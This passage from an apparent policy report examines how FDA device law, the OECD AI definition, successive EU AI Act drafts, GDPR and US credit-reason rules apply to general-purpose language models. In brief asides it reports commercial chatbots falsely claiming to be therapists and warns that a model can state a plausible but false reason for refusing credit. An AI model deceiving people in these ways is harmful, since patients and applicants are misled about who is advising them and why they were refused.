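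The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In June, Innolitics was unsure whether UpDoc's announcement concerned this clearance, from December 2025, or a newer one, but *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, treats it as concerning this one. If so, the spokesperson probably did not consider the app generative, because its dosing is ordinary arithmetic. The FDA has thus cleared a device that, according to its maker, uses a language model to talk to patients, but there is no sign that it has authorised one in which a language model makes the diagnosis or chooses the treatment.

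UpDoc's clearance came with a change plan that lists six kinds of change, such as new default glucose ranges, newly approved insulins, other ways of entering data and instructions in Spanish. The plan requires every change to leave the dosing logic predictable. Replacing the language model is not on the list. If the supplier retires the model, UpDoc will presumably have to decide whether the replacement affects safety enough to need a new clearance.

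A narrow product like this fits the old rule well because it has one use, one group of patients, a responsible company and outputs that someone can check against the doctor's rule. The language model inside it can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry, but that doesn't matter to the FDA because UpDoc does not sell it for those tasks.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools that draft radiology reports, most recently in November 2026 to one described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status brings closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit sale. The FDA has also started a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an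 AI voice agent.

### Health chatbots for the public

Many more people get medical advice from general chatbots than from any of these products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said over 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The service lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps, and OpenAI describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

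ChatGPT Health cannot use the exemption for doctors' software because it advises patients. It is outside the device rules only if OpenAI's description of its purpose is right, or if it counts as a low-risk wellness product. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's description is wrong. In their view, the service is intended to diagnose people from their symptoms and refer them to care, among other uses, and OpenAI has no real safeguards against people using it for more than that. They think the FDA should be obliged to step in.

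The FDA has not done so, and MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the agency's purview. The FDA has also loosened its approach to some wellness products. On the day it first revised the decision support guidance, it announced that it would not focus on some products that measure things like blood pressure and blood glucose, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It had objected to such a feature from WHOOP six months earlier.

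The gap is concerning. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the health technology hazards of 2026, as EMARKETER reported in *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking draws on the judgment of engineers, clinicians and other specialists, so it doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed or sent to a doctor in time.

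### What the FDA has asked its advisers and the public

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 and gave the agency its first broad advice on generative AI. The members discussed what evidence makers should supply before sale and how to detect whether a device gets worse afterwards. On 6 November 2025 the committee discussed mental health, using the hypothetical case of a prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression. It then considered how the risks would change if, for instance, people could buy the chatbot without a prescription.

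Several speakers at the second meeting were more worried about chatbots that nobody had submitted for review. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. A month later, *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models that act as therapists should count as medical devices. Steptoe notes that the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, so patients who want a reviewed one cannot get it.

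On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions. The paper's main proposal, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), is to assess such devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A maker would first put the device through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect care. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

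The FDA borrows from medical training because a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. That is sensible, and medical schools have the same difficulty with students, but an examiner still has to decide what counts as a pass. Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how a maker should write the requirements that its acceptance criteria come from, and thinks that question should have come first.

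The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz has heard similar suggestions from the FDA's device centre before and has found the centre reluctant to act on them.

For devices built on someone else's model, the paper suggests that the model's developer could submit a confidential file directly to the FDA. Reviewers could then see the developer's secrets without revealing them to the device maker. This would help with a problem that banks and Canadian departments also have, although submission would be voluntary. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

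None of these ideas are policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes no changes, according to its web page, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry them out. The ideas also concern products that already count as devices, so better device review would not affect a general chatbot whose maker never submits it for review.

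### The maker, the user and the doctor

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they reopened the question of who should be responsible for medical advice from a machine.

Business groups want the maker's claims to keep determining whether a product is a medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by their independence and the consequences of error, but asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. There is a good case for this. People have long looked up symptoms in encyclopaedias and search engines, and the FDA reviews neither. A company that wants to sell to hospitals will usually have to claim that its product does something medical, which will bring it under the rules. If medical use by the public were enough to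 make a product a device, every general chatbot would be one, and OpenAI might need clearance for updates unrelated to medicine.

The opposing argument is that a chatbot's provider knows far more about its users than an encyclopaedia's publisher did. OpenAI could count the people asking about their health, and then built a service for them. Under the FDA's own regulation, such knowledge can be evidence of intention. The 2021 limit on this evidence protects makers of authorised devices that doctors use in other ways, and ChatGPT is not an authorised device. The FDA therefore seems to have more room to act than it has used. It would have the strongest grounds against products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, and could leave the general chatbot alone. This division would be imperfect, because the general chatbot would still answer the same questions.

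A third group would place the responsibility on doctors, who hold licences and can be sued. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, which is mainly a matter for the states, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's job. Doctors' and hospitals' groups reject making doctors responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. These groups have an obvious interest in that position, but a family doctor cannot test a language model. Making doctors responsible also does not help people who turn to a chatbot because no doctor is available.

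The intended-use rule assumes that a product has a fixed purpose, and this assumption fails for general-purpose models. Under device law, a product's purpose comes from its maker, and the maker of a general-purpose model can truthfully decline to state a medical one. The rule has *held* for narrow products such as UpDoc's. The closest verdict for general chatbots is that it *never reached them*, although the FDA's regulation may be broad enough to cover some of them if officials chose to apply it.

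In the meantime, the rule affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", doing administrative work or following up on established guidelines. She said companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what evidence it will want, and that none of them really wants to go first.

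## The OECD definition and the first draft of the EU AI Act

US device law depends on a product's medical purpose, so the FDA can regulate software without first deciding whether it is AI. A rule about AI in general needs a definition of AI. OECD countries agreed on one in May 2019, as part of a set of non-binding principles. Governments have borrowed its wording for their own laws, which cover only what the definition covers.

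Under the 2019 wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A credit score fits easily. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, member countries revised the definition on 8 November 2023 to keep up with new technology, including generative AI. The OECD also published an explanation of the changes:

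| 2019 | November 2023 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can acquire objectives that no developer programmed |
| "makes" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input from people or machines is essential to how a system works |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" | Generative AI is clearly covered |
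| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use |

The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives. ChatGPT acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that its chatbot had no human-defined objectives and was therefore not an AI system. The argument would have been weak because engineers chose the goal of predicting the next word, and users supply an objective whenever they type a request.

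Adding "content" changed even less. The OECD describes content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so by its account the 2019 definition already covered generated text and images. The new word mainly removes the need to argue that generated text, such as a poem, is a kind of prediction. OECD countries have rewritten the definition, but they could probably have kept the old one and reinterpreted it.

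OECD member countries changed the definition of an AI system before finishing their wider review of the principles, because the OECD wanted it to match the rules that the EU, Japan and others were preparing. The definition in the EU's final AI Act, in *Article 3 Definitions*, follows the revised wording almost exactly.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021, listed "content" among a system's outputs before the OECD definition did. The Commission knew that software could generate text. The problem with its draft was the condition that triggered the duties.

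### Risk classes based on purpose

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next tier was "high-risk" systems, which were either safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for listed uses in areas such as education, hiring, credit and border control. Chatbot providers would have to make sure people were told that they were talking to a machine. Most other systems would face no new requirements.

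A system's class therefore depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that the term comes from EU product safety law. The FDA relies on much the same idea.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider of the finished system. The provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system was accurate and secure. It also had to assess whether the system conformed to the law, sometimes with an outside body, before putting the system on the market. The organisation using the system mainly had to follow the instructions and watch for problems.

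This suits a company that builds one product for one use. A company that makes essay-marking software for schools, for example, knows who its customers are, owns the essays it trained the software on, and can compare the software's marks with teachers' marks.

### A model without a purpose

The list of high-risk uses named specific uses in areas such as education and hiring, so it did not cover a general-purpose model that works with text. The model's maker could sell it to thousands of companies without taking on any of the high-risk duties. One recital mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models", but only to say that they should cooperate with providers "as appropriate".

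Suppose a five-person firm rents such a model and turns it into an essay marker. The firm is then the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the system a purpose that is on the list. It can meet some of the draft's requirements. For instance, it can have teachers mark 500 essays, compare their marks with the system's, and write instructions for schools.

The draft also required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The five people could check their own essays but not the rented model's training data, a difficulty Canadian departments share. They also could not describe the maker's design choices or repair a weakness in the model's weights. The draft placed these duties on whoever stated the system's purpose, and the model's maker, which could have performed them, had not stated one.

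On the four questions, the 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose language models themselves. When it covered a system built on one, it assigned obligations to a provider who could not meet all of them.

### What governments proposed before ChatGPT

The Council noticed the problem within months. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which Slovenia circulated on 29 November 2021 while it held the rotating presidency, added an article on "general purpose AI systems". It defined them as systems able to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. Under an accompanying recital, these systems should not count as having an intended purpose.

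Slovenia's solution was to exclude general-purpose systems. Selling or using one would not, by itself, bring it under the law. Anyone who sold or used one for a purpose the law covered, or built one into a system the law covered, would become the provider. The essay-marking firm would thus have kept all its duties. The model's maker was still only supposed to cooperate as appropriate, and this expectation still appeared only in a recital. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an early academic commentary, drew attention to the exclusion.

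France, which held the presidency next, reversed this approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (13 May 2022) deleted the Slovenian article and put duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. The provider would have to manage risks, check its data, write documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. It would also have to give companies building on its system the information they needed to comply. The French text left out logging and human oversight, which depend more on where people use the system.

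To make this work, France changed the meaning of the central term, "intended purpose", so that for a general-purpose system it would mean any possible high-risk use. A model's provider would then have had to consider essay marking, hiring, credit, border control and everything else on the list, including uses that no customer had in mind. This would have taken a great deal of work, much of it guesswork.

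Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from these duties, although a company with few employees may still have many others building on its model. A larger provider was exempt if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Because the provider of a general-purpose model always has some reason to expect misuse, a strict reading of this condition would have made the exclusion nearly worthless. A generous reading would have let any provider avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

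The Czech presidency finished the Council's position in the second half of 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported it as settled on 18 November. Member states' ambassadors sent ministers the text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which is dated 25 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December, the date of the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022). The governments kept the principle that high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, along with the opt-out for providers that excluded high-risk uses. But they left the Commission to work out how the requirements would apply, after a consultation and an impact study.

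The problem was known before ChatGPT. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months when the Commission published its draft, and Slovenia identified the missing purpose a year before ChatGPT was released. This suggests that the difficulty could have been foreseen in 2021, though it doesn't show what people writing rules in 2016 could have known.

The functions in the Slovenian and French definitions suggest that the two governments mostly had components in mind, such as a speech recogniser that a company builds into its own product. A finished chatbot that millions of people use directly for their own purposes fit that description less easily. However, Slovenia's rule covered a person who "uses" a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, and this provision later proved important.

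### From Parliament's article to the final law

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, when ChatGPT was well known. It went further than the Council and proposed to regulate foundation models regardless of their use. Before releasing one, a provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to control the quality of its data, document the model and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

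The two sides then had to agree on one text. A Council of the EU note put foundation models on the agenda for the fourth round of talks, in October 2023, but included no draft wording. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted to regulate uses of AI instead, and proposed that developers follow a code of conduct and publish model cards. France's position had changed greatly since its own text of May 2022. By November 2023 it had a prominent developer to protect, Mistral in Paris, and Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

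A later Council of the EU note lists foundation models among the last three topics on which negotiators needed a compromise. According to the note, the Council and Parliament both wanted to share responsibilities more fairly between the companies involved. The two announced a deal on 9 December, after what the Council's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) calls a three-day "marathon".

The rules for open models were among the final details. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a December draft, would have applied only certain duties to models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The final law similarly lets providers of open models skip the documentation, unless the models are among the most powerful, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Union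 (2024) published the law on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### Who has which duties now

The final Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Every provider of such a model has some duties, regardless of how the model is used. The provider must document the model for the authorities, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computing power, must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

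The duties attached to a system still depend on its purpose. The essay-marking firm remains the provider of a high-risk system and keeps most of the duties in the 2021 draft. It now has a right to information from the model's maker, and the Act requires the firm's data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". That is an improvement for the five people, but they still have to find out for themselves how well the model marks essays. The firm does not normally become the model's provider as well, because the Commission's guidelines reserve that role for companies that modify a model very heavily.

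Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose systems and dates back to the Slovenian text.

Analysing and filtering job applications is on the high-risk list. If the chatbot's provider has ruled out that use, an employer whose recruiter ranks the 200 CVs with a single prompt has arguably changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. If the chatbot's provider has instead advertised it for any office task, the employer can reply that it did not change the system's purpose, and that the chatbot's provider put a hiring tool on the market.

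When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over information. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is a weaker form of France's 2022 opt-out. A disclaimer no longer releases the model's maker from its own duties, but it can still leave the employer with duties the employer cannot perform.

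### Whether to regulate the model

The employers' federation BusinessEurope argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The same model may mark essays and suggest recipes, but only the marking can keep a pupil out of university. If the law regulates the model, the company behind the recipe app pays for safeguards the app doesn't need. Rules for models also have to classify them by technical features such as size, which Wang and colleagues consider a weak predictor of harm.

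The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued the opposite in an April 2023 brief signed by more than 50 experts. It said that risks from a model's training carry over into every product built on it, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Suppose a model gives lower marks to essays with the grammar of a second-language speaker. The same fault might affect how it judges CVs and complaint letters. The model's developer could correct the fault once, while a hundred firms using the model would each have to find it and work around it. A list of intended purposes would also miss some dangers, such as a chatbot helping someone design weapons, because no company sells a chatbot for that purpose.

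Both arguments are right, but about different faults. The maker is unlikely to find the problem with essays unless somebody tests the model on essays, and only the firm and its schools have a reason to do that. Once they find it, only the maker can remove it from the model. The Act does reasonably well at getting information from makers to the people who use their models. It does much less to get faults corrected, because an ordinary model's provider has to document the model but does not have to repair a fault that a customer reports.

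The EU's legislators rewrote the rule before it applied to anyone. They added duties for models but left the purpose-based structure mostly in place. The bans, the high-risk list and the duties on systems all still depend on use, and CEE Legal Matters expects intended purpose to decide where much of the burden falls.

The boundary between model and system also creates work for regulators, because the Commission's AI Office supervises models and national authorities supervise most systems. OpenAI makes both the model and the system in ChatGPT. The question of who should supervise such combinations was still open in April 2026, when it was one of five topics on which the presidency asked governments for room to negotiate (Council of the EU, 2026).

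### Postponing the high-risk duties

That note concerned the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

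The duties on general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 draft, have applied to new models since August 2025, but the high-risk duties central to that draft do not bind anyone yet. Because the high-risk duties have never been enforced, we don't know whether a small firm can meet them with the information it gets from a model's maker, or how an authority would treat the employer with the chatbot. That employer already has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Act's rules on high-risk hiring systems will not apply until December 2027.

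## Which assumptions failed, and which rules held

Most of the older rules survived in some form, but few did so without help from a court, a regulator or a new text. In this table, "failed" means the rule relied on an assumption that is untrue of general-purpose language models. "Partly" means the assumption still holds for some uses, or someone can restore it with effort. A dash means the rule did not rely on the assumption, or the assumption still holds.

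| Rule | Fixed purpose | Identifiable decision | Single deployer | Stable version | Checkable output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (automated decisions) | – | partly | failed | partly | – | Held by reinterpretation |
| GDPR purpose limitation | failed | – | – | – | – | Held by reinterpretation |
| GDPR lawful basis | – | – | – | – | – | Held for ordinary data |
| GDPR accuracy and erasure | – | – | partly | – | – | Held by reinterpretation |
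| Canada's directive | failed | – | failed | partly | – | Trigger held; duty to keep software rewritten |
| GDPR Article 35 (impact assessment) | partly | – | partly | partly | – | Held |
| Model cards | failed | – | – | partly | failed | Rewritten |
| US bank guidance | – | – | partly | failed | failed | Excluded the models |
| US device rules | failed | – | partly | partly | partly | Held for narrow products; never reached general chatbots |
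| OECD definition | partly | – | – | – | – | Rewritten |
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | failed | – | failed | – | – | Rewritten |

The assumptions of a fixed purpose and a single deployer each caused trouble in seven of the eleven rows, but fixed purpose failed outright in five and single deployer in only three. They tie at seven partly because five of the rows come from the GDPR. If the GDPR counted as one row, there would be seven rows, and fixed purpose would cause trouble in six and single deployer in five.

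The assumption that there is an identifiable decision appears only once among the failures, even though much of the early debate was about automated decisions. This is because only the GDPR's Article 22 and Canada's directive depend on a decision at all, not because the assumption is sound. Canada avoided most of the difficulty by covering software that assists an official.

The GDPR's duty of accuracy and its limits on using sensitive data ran into problems that the five columns mostly don't cover. Both rules depend on a sixth assumption, that an organisation can find the data it holds about a person, which went unstated because it was plainly true of a credit file.

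### Responsibility along a supply chain

The single-deployer assumption was failing before general-purpose models arrived. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) traces this to a change in how companies make software. They used to write a program, perhaps with some parts from elsewhere, and hand over the finished product, but now they often connect services that other companies continue to run. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers it doesn't own.

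AI services follow the same pattern. Cobbe and colleagues mention university exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackaged GPT-3. In both cases, the supplier kept control of the underlying model while another firm chose how to use it. A firm may understand little about companies even one or two steps away in the supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

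According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a language model's supply chain can add its own system prompt, but can see only the prompts it wrote. Suppose a model's provider tells it to be cautious about money, a software firm tells it to flag incomplete files, and a lender tells it to recommend refusing flagged applicants. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, but together they might lead the model to recommend refusing someone who left an optional box blank, and none of the three firms can read all the instructions that led to that result.

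Most proposed rules for algorithms nevertheless assume that some organisation can control the system, as Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes in discussing the article. Cobbe and colleagues say that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, but that it takes more work to identify. They offer no specific remedy.

They also argue that providers arrange these chains to keep control and commercial advantage while limiting their own legal risk. If so, some of the confusion about responsibility comes from contracts and business models, which legislators can change. It is hard to say how much, because researchers still have little evidence on who supplies whom (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

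### What interpretation could repair

Courts and regulators had the most success interpreting the words that determine when a rule applies. "Decision", "purpose" and "processing" are broad enough to cover things their drafters had never seen. Interpretation also worked, though less satisfactorily, when a regulator accepted an easier measure in place of an impossible one, such as a filter instead of erasure.

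Interpretation helped much less when a rule placed duties on the wrong organisation. The CJEU could treat SCHUFA as a decision-maker partly because SCHUFA was already a controller with duties under the GDPR. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no comparable role for the maker of a general-purpose model, so EU legislators had to create one.

Rewriting a rule did not always help. Canada's Treasury Board changed its clause on keeping a copy of the software, but a department that rents a closed model still cannot comply. OECD countries rewrote a definition that they could probably have kept. A wider definition in the US bank guidance would have covered letters drafted by a language model, but it would not have provided a way to judge them.

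### A chatbot's wrong advice about a fare

Some older duties don't have most of these problems because they apply regardless of how a system works. One is a business's duty to take care over what it tells its customers.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that the site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within the week. Air Canada eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but did not give a refund.

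Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

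Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a case about generative AI, but nobody showed that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

To hold Air Canada liable, the tribunal needed to find a misleading statement, a customer who reasonably relied on it, and a loss. It could do that without knowing what the chatbot was, who had built it or whether anyone had changed it since, which is part of why the case is useful here. The airline could not avoid liability by pointing to a supplier, though it might have had a contract claim against one.

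Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and the airline offered little evidence that it had. A later case could be harder to decide if the company showed that it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and corrected every error it found. Reed and colleagues point out that liability for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions its user took. A court would then have to decide how much testing is enough for a system that can answer almost anything, a question the bank supervisors left open.

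The remedy also works only if the customer relied on the chatbot's error, noticed it and can prove it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. A job applicant whose CV a chatbot ranked 147th has no such evidence and never relied on anything the chatbot wrote.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. A lender must state the principal reasons, and the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against someone, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

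The commentary gives a method that suits a points-based score. The lender compares the refused applicant with people who barely passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. Suppose people near the pass mark average 40 points for the share of their credit limit in use, 35 for payment history and 20 for length of credit record. If the applicant got 15, 30 and 18, the shortfalls are 25, 5 and 2, so the main reason for the refusal is the share of the credit limit in use.

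The duty to explain a credit refusal survives because the refusal triggers it and the lender is responsible for meeting it. In a September 2023 circular, printed in the Federal Register the next year, the CFPB (2024) confirmed that the duty applies to every credit decision, including those that use "black-box" models the lender does not understand. A lender also may not just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income.

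A language model can make that mistake convincingly. It has no points to compare, and Reed and colleagues warn that its explanation of its reasoning "has no necessary connection with the truth". The model might base a refusal on the applicant's profession but cite high debt, because refusals usually mention debt. The lender would then send the applicant a clear, specific and false reason, and neither of them would be likely to find out.

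A careful lender can get around this in two ways. It can test the model on altered files, as the employer could with CVs. Or it can use the language model only to extract facts from documents and let an ordinary scorecard make the decision. The scorecard's reasons would then be the real ones, provided the model extracted the facts correctly. A lender that does neither should not let the model decide, so in practice the duty works as a partial ban on models that nobody can explain.

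The duty still applies, but the federal guidance on AI has been withdrawn. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2023 circular and a 2022 circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final and the bureau was still reviewing the documents. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of them.

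The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. But the bureau no longer states plainly that complexity is no excuse, which removes some of the pressure on lenders.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one makes the reasons less useful, because the bureau now holds that the Act does not cover "disparate impact", meaning a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. Consumer lawyers are asking a federal court to strike down the amendments.

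Yet the 2023 circular described the notices as a tool for detecting discrimination. An applicant may learn that their employment record counted against them. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that such records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A proxy that no lender chose on purpose would be harder to act against under the amended regulation.

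### Were the rules already weak?

General-purpose models may not be the only cause of the failures in the table. In 2017, before the GDPR applied and before these models arrived, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi warned in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the regulation's protections against automated decisions might prove "toothless".

"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." distinguished two kinds of explanation. A company can explain how its credit-scoring system works in general, even before anyone applies, or how the system weighed one applicant's data, which it can do only afterwards. It argued that the GDPR's binding articles guarantee only a limited explanation of the first kind. The right to have a particular decision explained appears in the preamble, which is not binding, and legislators seemed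 to have deliberately left it out of the articles after including it in an earlier draft. It was also unclear whether Article 22 prohibited automated decisions or merely let people object to them.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that no GDPR provision is called a "right to explanation", but that the right is not "illusory" because the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation would be a complete remedy even if it existed.

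The CJEU has since rejected the narrower reading on both points. In *SCHUFA*, it treated Article 22 as a prohibition. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it required an explanation of what a company actually did with the person's data. But Wachter and colleagues were right that the text was unclear. The court settled the first point more than seven years after the GDPR's adoption, and the second after almost nine.

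Some of the failures in the table may come from weaknesses the rules already had. One test is whether the same fault appears when the rule is applied to a credit score. For Article 22 and model cards, it often does. Other faults disappear, because a Canadian department can keep a copy of a scoring program, a lender can correct a wrong address, and a bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. General-purpose models, or the way companies supply them, better explain those faults.

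### Weak enforcement and deliberate exemptions

Another explanation is that the rules were adequate but regulators did not enforce them. This explains the missing rulings well. The Garante lost its fine in a dispute over which country's authority had jurisdiction, the ICO closed the Snap case without an order, and the FDA seems to have more power over health chatbots than it has used. A bolder regulator might have settled whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training its models.

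Stricter enforcement would not have helped much with duties that nobody can perform. Fining OpenAI over a false birthday would not give it a way to correct the date inside the model, although a large enough fine might persuade it to look harder for a way. Enforcing the Canadian clause more strictly would have stopped departments from renting closed models for the decisions the clause covers. Some people would welcome that, but the government does not seem to have intended it.

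The US bank guidance fits a third explanation, that the authorities chose to exclude language models, since Britain and Canada included them. The FDA also relaxed its approach to some software and wellness products in 2026. In finance, the exclusion was part of a wider retreat from detailed guidance, since many of the 67 documents the CFPB withdrew covered matters such as overdraft fees and medical debt. Language models therefore probably played a smaller part than the AI rules alone would suggest.

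Regulators' decisions to exclude the technology explain less in Europe, where Slovenia proposed to exclude general-purpose systems from the AI Act but other governments reversed that within six months. Choice and novelty also overlap as explanations, since the bank agencies said they excluded the technology because it was new.

### Why law falls out of step

*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, explains the problems new technology causes for law more precisely than the common complaint that law is too slow. People write rules with the activities of their time in mind, and new technology makes other activities possible. A new activity may need a rule of its own, or nobody may know how an existing rule applies to it. An existing rule may cover too much or too little, or may become obsolete because the conditions that justified it have gone.

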